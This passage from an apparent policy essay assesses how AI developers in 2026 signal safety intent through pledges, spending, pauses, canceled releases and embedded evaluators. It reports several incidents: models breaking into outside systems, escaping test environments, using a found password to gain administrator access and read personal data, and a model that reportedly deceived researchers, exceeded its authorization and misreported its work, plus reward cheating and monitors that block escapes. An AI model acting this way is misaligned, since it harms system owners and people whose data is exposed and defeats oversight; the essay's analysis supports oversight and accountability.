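- *Safe loners* refuse to commit but always work safely.
- *Conditional cooperators* work safely if the other side also commits, and unsafely if it doesn't. They never punish anyone.
- *Punishers* do the same, but also punish a partner that breaks its commitment.
- *Cheats* commit and then work unsafely.
- *Open risk-takers* refuse to commit and work unsafely.

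(The names are simplified. In the paper they are AS-out, AS-in, PS, AU-in and AU-out.)

Under peer punishment, the betrayed developer slows down the one that broke its pledge but also loses some speed. Under institutional punishment, an outside body such as the United Nations slows the pledge-breaker without slowing the other developer, so the model doesn't need developers who act as punishers. In both versions, developers who openly take risks go unpunished because they have broken no promise.

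Han and colleagues then model how strategies spread among 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try another strategy at random. The outcome depends mainly on the chance that unsafe work ends in disaster. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the paper's formulas give three ranges. If that chance is above about 78 percent, developers choose safety on their own. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if all of them worked safely, but competition pushes them to take risks. Below 33 percent, they earn more by taking risks even when everyone does.

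Commitments produced the best outcome for developers in all three ranges of danger. Open risk-takers dominated when danger was low, punishers when it was moderate, and safe loners when it was high. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not anyone had promised to avoid it, did worse. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking even where developers would have gained from it. When it did the punisher a lot of harm, too much unsafe work remained when danger was moderate. Institutional punishment gave similar results, though smaller penalties had weaker effects in the moderate range.

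The commitment works in the dangerous middle range because it is conditional. A punisher that meets an open risk-taker also takes risks, so it doesn't fall behind. This addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because under an agreement like the one in the model, Anthropic would have to hold back only if its competitors had signed too.

These assumptions favor risk-taking, however. Han and colleagues count only what the developers earn, so a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. This is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can fall in the range where more risk-taking is desirable. If bystanders' losses counted, the range in which unsafe work is acceptable would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. Punishing every unsafe developer would then look much more sensible.

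Detection is also perfect in the model, and punishment can be severe. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe developer. No existing fine is nearly that severe. When punishment is inefficient, some cheats survive. The paper contains simulations and no data on real companies, so it can show why a conditional pledge might work but can't predict that one will.

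Han and colleagues think ordinary contracts could enforce a safety agreement, without the legal arrangements that the windfall clause needs. This seems optimistic, since somebody would still have to inspect a competitor's laboratory. But their formulas do show a limit of the windfall clause. The size of the prize has almost no effect on the results as long as it is far larger than what developers earn before anyone wins. A clause that took half of every winner's prize would therefore leave the temptation to cut corners almost unchanged.

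### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is a voluntary "statement of principles" under which the companies will maintain "robust internal controls".

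The accord has none of the features that give the other devices force. Nobody can sue a company that breaks it, it carries no fine, and a signatory can leave at any time. The phrase "robust internal controls" is vague enough for almost any company to claim that it already has them. Refusing in front of the president would have been awkward and signing risked little, so careful and careless companies had the same reason to sign. Musk signed although his AI company had released Grok 4 without a model card.

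As with the 2023 White House commitments, a breach could still do some damage to a company's reputation. But the pressure OpenAI faced over the following weeks came from California, which announced its subpoena within days of the ceremony and filed its lawsuit in mid-November.

### Whether an act required by law can still signal intent

Legal enforcement seems to stop a pledge from signaling intent. If the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, publishing one shows only that a company would rather comply than pay a fine. In the small model, an effective law binds careless developers without revealing which ones they are.

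This objection applies fully to uniform duties, such as those in the EU's Act, but less to SB 53, which lets each company choose how much to promise. A developer that writes precise thresholds and deadlines into its framework gives the Attorney General something definite to enforce, which a careless developer would rather avoid. The fines are so small that this adds only modest risk, but a precise promise still reveals more about a developer's intent than it did before the law.

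Supporting a law before it passes can also be a signal, because the supporter makes its own future obligations more likely, but the cost is often low. If a careless developer's support raises a bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and the law would cost that developer 10 on the small model's scale, the support has an expected cost of 0.5. A little goodwill from regulators is enough to make that worthwhile. The developer may even benefit overall if the law burdens its competitors more, or if supporting a mild bill helps it avoid a strict one.

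OpenAI's record shows how much the timing of support matters. It opposed California's 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, too late to affect the outcome. It later backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, found the company's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the new request.

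OpenAI's request for the amendment is better evidence of intent than its belated endorsement, since the amendment would have required the company to monitor its own unreleased models. But the request came in the last days of the legislative session, when success was doubtful and OpenAI needed to repair its reputation. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendment failed, although it could have promised to do so without a law.

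## Money spent and revenue given up for safety

A developer that spends money or gives up sales for safety bears the cost before anyone judges its intentions, so the cost doesn't depend on a regulator enforcing it. But as in the small model, even a large cost is informative only if a careless developer would not find it worth paying.

### Four questions about a cost

Outsiders can't observe what a careless developer would be willing to pay, but they can ask four questions about any payment or delay:

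1. How large is the cost compared with the company's revenue?
2. Would the company have paid it anyway?
3. Does it also improve the product or bring useful publicity?
4. Could a careless competitor copy it cheaply?

The burden of a cost depends on the developer's revenue and savings. A large developer may earn in a morning a sum that would ruin a start-up. Anthropic had raised US$141 billion by October 2026 and still held US$131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It could easily survive a delay that would bankrupt a poorer competitor.

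Some costs would arise even if a company didn't care about safety. A government may order a delay, or an AI model may have faults that customers wouldn't tolerate. An observer should subtract these costs, along with whatever the company gets back through a better product. Publicity is harder to account for. Every signal of careful intent is meant to win trust, and the small model already includes that reward as V. But a company that calls its AI model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power, even to people who doubt the company's motives.

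Suppose a delay appears to cost a company 100. If the product needed repairs that would have held it up for most of that time, the company would perhaps have lost 60 of the 100 anyway. If the repairs and the publicity later bring in 25, the net cost is only 15. A careless competitor in the same position would also delay if trust was worth more than 15 to it, so the fourth question matters most.

### Staff, computing power and testing

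In November 2026 Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to work on safety. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, lists their new areas as security, monitoring, safeguards and *alignment* (making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions). If each employee costs US$1 million a year, which is only a guess, 100 of them cost about half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic loses more by giving up the work they would otherwise have done on new models. Nobody outside the company can estimate the value of that work, or easily tell whether the employees later return to it.

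Computing power is a much bigger expense. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic spent US$8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue of US$16.3 billion. One percent of that spending is about US$90 million, so a large sum for safety can still be a small share of the total. The share is more informative than the sum, but outsiders rarely learn it. For example, the estimate that OpenAI's Superalignment team received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute came from journalists, not from OpenAI.

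Even an honest figure for safety spending would depend on what the company counted. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, and it also makes the model easier to sell. Accounting rules don't define safety spending, so two companies with identical budgets could report very different amounts.

Anthropic also told investors that it had committed US$200 million to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports both this commitment and an agreement to spend at least US$110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. At its average rate in the first half of the year, Anthropic earned US$200 million in a little over two days. The research may be valuable, but a careless company of the same size could easily commit as much.

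Spending on security is weak evidence that a developer cares about safety, because a careless company would also want to protect its models. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures protect the public if they keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but they also protect Anthropic's most valuable property. The number of fixes means little without some measure of how serious the issues were.

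Better monitoring is also a weak signal of intent. OpenAI's new tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model, and pause the model's work if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Both companies announced these tools after their own models had broken into other organizations' computers. By then almost any developer would have wanted such tools, if only to avoid lawsuits.

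Turning away customers is potentially a much stronger signal. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. That is US$1.7 billion to US$2.3 billion, out of total revenue of about US$33 billion. Anthropic earns money from these customers while it investigates them, and then restricts or blocks their access, so a careless company would have good reason to investigate slowly.

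But the percentage is hard to interpret because it could fall if Anthropic removed offenders sooner or if it looked for fewer of them. Some violations of commercial terms may also harm only Anthropic, in which case enforcing the rules is ordinary business.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Revenue that a company gives up is even harder to measure than money it spends, because nobody can observe the sales it would have made. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models, training or contracts, citing safety or ethical reasons.

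| Action | When | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos | February to June 2026 | The model's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks in summer, longer for its largest planned run | The need to secure its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic suspends some security tests and riskier training | Summer, mostly over by September 1 | Unauthorized access to outside systems by its models |
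| OpenAI stops training its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model's brief access to the internet |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September, with a successor on November 17 | The model's failure to stay within its authorization |
| Anthropic keeps two limits on military use | From September 2025, still in court in November 2026 | Opposition to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
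| Anthropic postpones training its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | Stronger security and alignment |

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, explains that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first.

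Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the remark. The financial loss is unknown. Mowshowitz's figures imply revenue of roughly US$11.6 billion in the second quarter, so each 1 percent that a public release added to that quarter's sales would have been worth about US$116 million. The loss was easier to bear because Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly even without the release.

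Anthropic may have had other reasons to withhold the model. A publicly available hacking tool could have exposed the company to lawsuits. Anthropic was still adding computing capacity and may have struggled to run a large new model for everyone. The announcement also advertised the model's power, and many people suspected that marketing was the motive. Public evidence doesn't rule out any of these explanations, though marketing alone would hardly have required withholding the model for months.

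Government pressure is a less likely explanation for the April decision, because the US government did not publicly intervene until June 12, when it barred foreign nationals from using the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic suspended both for all users, and the government lifted its restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in June, reportedly at the government's request. Obeying an order or an official request shows little about a company's own willingness to hold a model back.

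Before the June shutdown, officials worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and Amodei tried to persuade them that it didn't need to be withdrawn. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thought Amodei was right, because the supposed flaw amounted to asking Fable to fix faulty code, and other available models could easily find the same weaknesses. The episode shows that Anthropic's restraint in April applied to a danger it recognized itself and not to every danger officials raised, but given this argument, it doesn't show that the company was careless.

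### Pauses after security incidents

In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Models trained this way can learn to earn the reward by cheating, so the paused training was plausibly relevant to the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

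OpenAI also slowed work on its new flagship model, Astra. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. The delay for customers was short, as the company released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported 2025 figures for OpenAI of US$34 billion in costs and US$13.07 billion in revenue. Those costs average about US$1.3 billion every two weeks, which is a rough upper limit on the loss from two weeks of disruption, since only part of OpenAI's work stopped. OpenAI could also have reduced the loss by using some of the idle computers for other research or for customers.

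OpenAI's September pause was broader but shorter. A research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The resumed training took place without internet access.

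Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after four of its models entered outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left an environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access and read someone's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had resumed most of the suspended work under new safeguards by the beginning of September.

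These pauses are weak evidence of careful intent because a careless company would also have had strong reasons to stop. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might complain or sue. Another break-in during the same weeks would have been very hard to explain to a court. A brief pause was close to the least a company could do, although continuing to train without one would have revealed something alarming about the company.

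A pause after an incident can still show how competent and candid a company is. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, then disclosed that the agents had found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, also found several new vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. These findings are more informative than the length of the pause, because outsiders made some of them and a company that only wanted to look busy would have had no reason to search so hard for embarrassing flaws.

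### OpenAI's canceled model

In late September, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected a major improvement in how well the model handled tasks without human help.

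OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so cancelling GPT-6.1 delayed an improved model by only about two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 had been due. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime, and OpenAI had launched two other models just before the cancellation. It therefore lost only the extra sales that a better model would have brought and whatever it had spent on the parts of GPT-6.1 that it couldn't reuse.

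Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the cancelled model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. These failings would also be a good commercial reason to cancel, because a business that lets a model work unsupervised needs to know that it won't open the wrong files or misreport what it did. The Hugging Face incident had made any further misconduct more damaging to OpenAI, which was also raising money at a valuation of US$1.25 trillion.

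OpenAI's cancellation shows that a failed test could stop the planned release of a flagship model, which a written framework cannot show on its own. But the test concerned a fault that customers would have noticed. The cancellation would have been more informative if the model had worked well for paying users and been dangerous only to other people.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a US$200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the company's court petition, the department insisted that September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that in March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two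 laws, which stopped defense contractors from using its technology in their work for the department.

The contract was worth about 17 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025, but only about 1 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic much more than the contract, since it also affects sales to other companies and may discourage customers that hope to work for the Pentagon later.

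Anthropic probably didn't foresee this penalty when it first refused, because no US company had ever received such a designation. The initial refusal is therefore weaker evidence of its intent than the penalty suggests. Its conduct after March is stronger evidence, because it kept both limits when it knew how severely the government would penalize it.

Courts have disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) names Karen LeCraft Henderson as the dissenting judge. The majority concluded that the government had excluded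 Anthropic because the company refused a specific contract term, not because it advocated AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The difference affects what the losses show about Anthropic's intent. If the majority is right, Anthropic could probably have avoided the penalty by giving way on the two limits, so it chose to accept its losses to keep them. If the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, giving way might not have been enough, and some of the losses reveal more about the government than about Anthropic.

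On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. The challenge was still unresolved a month later, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that federal contractors using Claude remained exposed to legal risk and disruption.

Anthropic may have gained from refusing, since some customers and employees dislike military surveillance and the dispute brought the company a lot of attention. It may also have worried about liability if Claude helped kill the wrong people. But a careless competitor could not have copied the refusal without risking its own government business, because in June the government told its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how it uses their technology. Of the actions in 2026, the refusal does best on the fourth question.

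Anthropic's refusal is evidence mainly of its views on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company could feel strongly about both and still skimp on testing its models. Anthropic was also not refusing all national security work, since its engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

A refusal that reassures people worried about surveillance can make a supplier look unreliable to the military. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and it cited a case in which the model had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found this concern reasonable without finding any hostile intent.

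### A delay without an incident

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would postpone *pre-training*, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by then. The essay argues that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong," though in this case Anthropic held back before anything in particular had gone wrong with the new model.

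This kind of delay can reveal more about intent than the summer pauses, because a careless company has no obvious reason to stop when there is no emergency. But it is also harder to verify. The public knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had seen its original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates, and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

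Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is some independent evidence that the delay was real. In it, Anthropic had already disclosed on October 26 that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The stated reason was to protect the model and other intellectual property from theft. By late November Anthropic was also emphasizing alignment. Its plans may have grown in the meantime, or it may have stressed a different benefit to a different audience.

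Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. But the effect on current sales was probably very small, because Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, and a model that had not begun training could not have earned anything for months.

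Computing supply is another possible explanation for the delay. Anthropic expected to receive the last of a large block of computing capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, in December. A training run that began in January could use that capacity, while one that began in November would have competed with paying customers for a smaller supply. The dates may be a coincidence, and Anthropic has not given this as a reason, but the delay would have cost the company much less if it was already short of computers.

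Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced funds that track them to buy shares. Investors had also known about the delay since October, before the shares began trading on November 19. They could not easily have stopped it, because the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the total vote on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

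The delay went slightly further than Anthropic's recent promises. The company had dropped its general pledge to pause, and Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that it would not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt, so the restriction's effect depends heavily on how Anthropic classifies its own projects.

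*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Anthropic could be sincere about a delay that is far too short. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A six-week delay would offset only a small part of that acceleration.

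METR reached its estimate by reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR could use the same access to check when pre-training was originally due to start, whether computers were available in November, and what Anthropic did with them instead.

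## Installment costs and reducible costs

Outside evaluators could check whether Anthropic really postponed its training run, but only while the company gives them access. Such access is an installment cost because a company that grants it must keep committing staff time, giving up secrecy and risking an embarrassing finding. A refundable deposit is a reducible cost because the company pays at the start and recovers the money if it keeps its word. An audience has to judge whether installments will continue and whether a deposit's refund really depends on the company's conduct.

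### Two discounts on future payments

Quek gives two reasons to treat a promised payment as a weaker signal than one already made. A *time discount* applies because a bill due in several years is less of a burden than one due today. A *commitment discount* applies if the sender may stop paying. Neither affects a sunk cost, since the sender has already spent the money.

Suppose a developer promises to pay an outside monitor 10 a year for five years, starting a year from now. The payments total 50. If the developer discounts each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay (a yearly discount factor of 0.9), the promise costs it 36.9 in today's terms. If the audience also thinks there is only an 80 percent chance each year that the payments will continue, the expected cost is 20.7.

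| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised payment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| After the time discount | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 36.9 |
| After both discounts | 7.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 20.7 |

The commitment discount compounds, so by the fifth year the audience sees only a 33 percent chance that the developer is still paying.

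The audience should estimate the developer's discount factor rather than apply the audience's own, because the signal depends on what the promise costs the developer. A company that fears losing its market within a year will care little about a payment due in five years. A fixed payment also becomes easier to bear as a company grows. If revenue doubles every year, the fifth annual payment takes one-sixteenth the share of revenue that the first did. A payment set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem.

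People may not discount at a steady rate. Quek cites behavioral economics research suggesting that the perceived value of a future payment falls quickly over the first few periods and slowly after that. At a steady factor of 0.9, postponing the whole program by a year would reduce its cost by 3.7, and canceling the final payment would reduce it by 5.9. An audience that discounts the near future steeply might care more about the late start than about the canceled payment.

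### Holding the sender to its payments

A single figure of 80 percent does not show the difference between careful and careless developers. The cost is 36.9 for a careful developer that expects to make all five payments, but only 9 for a careless one that plans to stop after the first. If one payment is enough to win the trust it wants, the promise costs less for the careless developer, which it is supposed to deter.

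Quek concludes that installments of this kind may need support from a tied-hands signal, such as a contract with a cancellation fee. In the example, the four payments remaining just after the first are worth about 31, so with a fee of 31 or more the developer would gain nothing by canceling. If the contract raised the chance of continued payment from 80 to 98 percent a year, the expected cost of the promise would rise from 20.7 to 34.8. A sender may also be unable to escape an installment for practical reasons, and Quek mentions physical objects that are more expensive to dismantle than to maintain.

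A law can hold developers to their payments too, though a contract that a developer chose to sign is better evidence of its intentions.

Governments have more trouble binding themselves. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, at least US$84 million a year. One year's budget would do little to show a lasting commitment, because a later Congress could cut the funding.

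An audience can also learn from a missed payment. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful developers make the first payment 95 percent of the time and careless ones 65 percent. If the developer misses the payment, the observer should lower its estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50 percent to about 13 percent. If the developer pays, the estimate rises only to 59 percent. If the same odds apply each year, five payments in a row raise it to 87 percent.

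Installments therefore have one advantage over sunk costs. Each new payment is evidence about the people who approved it, whereas a grant that a company made two years ago shows nothing about managers who arrived last month. That evidence is useful only if outsiders notice when the payments stop, and a developer can avoid an obvious stop by shrinking its payments gradually. If it reduced the monitor's budget by a fifth every year, starting with the first payment, the promise would again cost it 20.7, but outsiders would have no missed payment to react to.

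Even a fully guaranteed installment can fail as a signal. Patell and Guest find that installments, like sunk costs, cannot distinguish an aggressive state from a restrained one when the state sending the signal expects to gain a decisive lead over its rival.

### Recurring audits and incident reports

The auditor's fee is usually the smallest cost of an audit. Staff also have to collect records and answer questions, and the auditor may find a problem that delays a release. The risk of delay is greater for a careless company, so a voluntary audit is more informative than an equally expensive donation. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one. A five-year appointment that the company cannot end early would be a much stronger signal than five one-year appointments. Illinois will require recurring audits from 2028, whatever a developer intends.

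A promise to report incidents costs a developer something only when things go wrong. Suppose that each reported incident costs 3 units of lost trust, and that a careful developer has one incident a year and a careless one has four. Honest reporting then costs the careful developer 3 a year and the careless one 12, so the promise could help outsiders tell them apart. But if the careless developer monitors its models badly and notices only one incident in four, its cost also falls to 3 and it looks as careful as the other.

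A company is also most tempted to stop reporting when an incident is worst. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. According to Reuters, OpenAI kept the incident quiet while its executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. If the report is right, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's disclosures would have underestimated its problems that summer.

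IFP wants Congress to pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection for automated AI research. The two measures support each other, because employees can reveal incidents that a company noticed but did not report. Neither helps much with incidents that nobody noticed, which is one reason to put outsiders inside the company.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic made a promise of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The essay's first of three proposed steps was for AI companies to admit *embedded evaluators*, independent reviewers who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for competitors or a law.

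Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says the evaluators should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine a model's alignment during training. Prothom Alo adds that they would have access to relevant tools and to the company's internal process for assessing risks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent.

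An evaluator who sees only the finished model can measure how it behaves in tests but cannot tell whether staff ignored a warning during training. An evaluator working on site during training could compare the company's internal records with its public claims.

"Employee-like" access could still be limited or revoked. A junior employee may be unable to open the most important files, and an employer can dismiss its employees. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and on its own, so it can presumably end the arrangement unless it has signed a contract that prevents this. Ending it would hurt the company's reputation, particularly after its chief executive urged the whole industry to do the same. The word "permanent" is therefore a tied-hands signal that supports a series of installments. The strength of the commitment also depends on details such as who pays the evaluators, whether they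 can publish a finding without the company's consent, and whether anyone outside would learn that their access had shrunk.

Sam Altman responded at once. Prothom Alo quotes him as saying that Anthropic's commitment to evaluators was "a great idea, and we will do the same", and that more information would follow soon. That promise set no start date or term of its own, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken it. Elon Musk also said that he agreed with Amodei, but that did not commit his company to admitting evaluators.

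By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to the second part of Amodei's essay. This counts for more than the September promise because Anthropic had started to bear the cost, though a few weeks of access show little about whether it will last. Amodei also proposed a federal or state law on advanced AI with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. If such a law passed, Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

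Amodei wants competitors to copy Anthropic's practices. When a job candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give competitors an exaggerated idea of how much it helps recruitment.

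If Amodei is right about recruitment, embedded evaluators bring Anthropic a benefit that offsets part of their cost. A careless company could get that benefit too, at least until the evaluators reported their findings. If every leading developer admits evaluators, doing so will no longer set Anthropic apart, but it could still make the industry safer.

### What accounting for chips can establish

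CSET's two examples of installment costs are verifying AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centers. Both require a developer or state to keep paying for equipment and inspections and to keep giving up some secrecy. Their value as signals depends on what inspectors can find out.

The simplest form of chip accounting is an inventory. If inspectors know how many chips a data center holds and how long the chips ran, they can calculate the most computing it could have done. They can't tell from these figures whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or testing an old model for dangerous abilities. To find out, they need records of each task and a way to confirm that the records are true.

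Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it and comparing the results. Suppose a developer divides its record of the run into many segments, and 5 percent of them are false. If inspectors repeat 50 segments chosen at random, and repeating a false segment always exposes it, they have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one. Inspectors might also repeat the safety tests to confirm that the developer reported the scores honestly. But a model that passes those tests may still be dangerous in other conditions.

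Checking declared work cannot rule out undeclared work. To do that, inspectors would have to account for all the chips in known data centers and show that nobody had hidden a data center or linked many chips in scattered places. Patell and Guest note that a rival state might need to track large amounts of computing power across the United States to be confident of this. A government might well consider such tracking too intrusive.

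Other limits come from the models themselves. Patell and Guest say the technology for verifying the abilities and tendencies of known AI systems is at a relatively early stage and is harder to apply when a developer wants to protect its methods. The results of an inspection may also go out of date quickly, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would therefore have to show that nobody had altered the model since they examined it. Some researchers have proposed building limits into the chips, which would make the commitment harder to abandon, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the necessary technology could take several years to develop.

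Chip accounting works better for narrower promises. Outsiders learned only from anonymous sources how much of OpenAI's computing power its Superalignment team received. An independent auditor could have reported that amount each year without searching the country for hidden data centers, because the promise concerned only one team's share.

### Three ways to offset a cost

A reducible cost is a better signal than an equal sunk cost if only an honest sender can expect to recover it. Quek describes three ways a state that threatens war can offset such a cost by fighting. A state or company that offers an assurance of restraint would have to offset the cost by keeping its promise.

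A state that buys weapons before a crisis has already paid part of the cost of fighting. This lowers the remaining cost and makes its threat to fight more believable. Quek observes that a student who has already taken graduate courses similarly shows that they are serious about doing a PhD.

A developer that promises to test its next model could pay an outside laboratory in advance, with no refund if it skips the tests. Suppose the tests cost 10, with 6 in fees and 4 in delay. Skipping them would save a careless developer 10 before it has paid the fees, but only 4 afterwards. If the expected penalty for breaking the promise is 5, paying in advance changes that developer's best choice from skipping the tests to running them. An honest developer loses almost nothing by paying early, since it would have paid the fees anyway.

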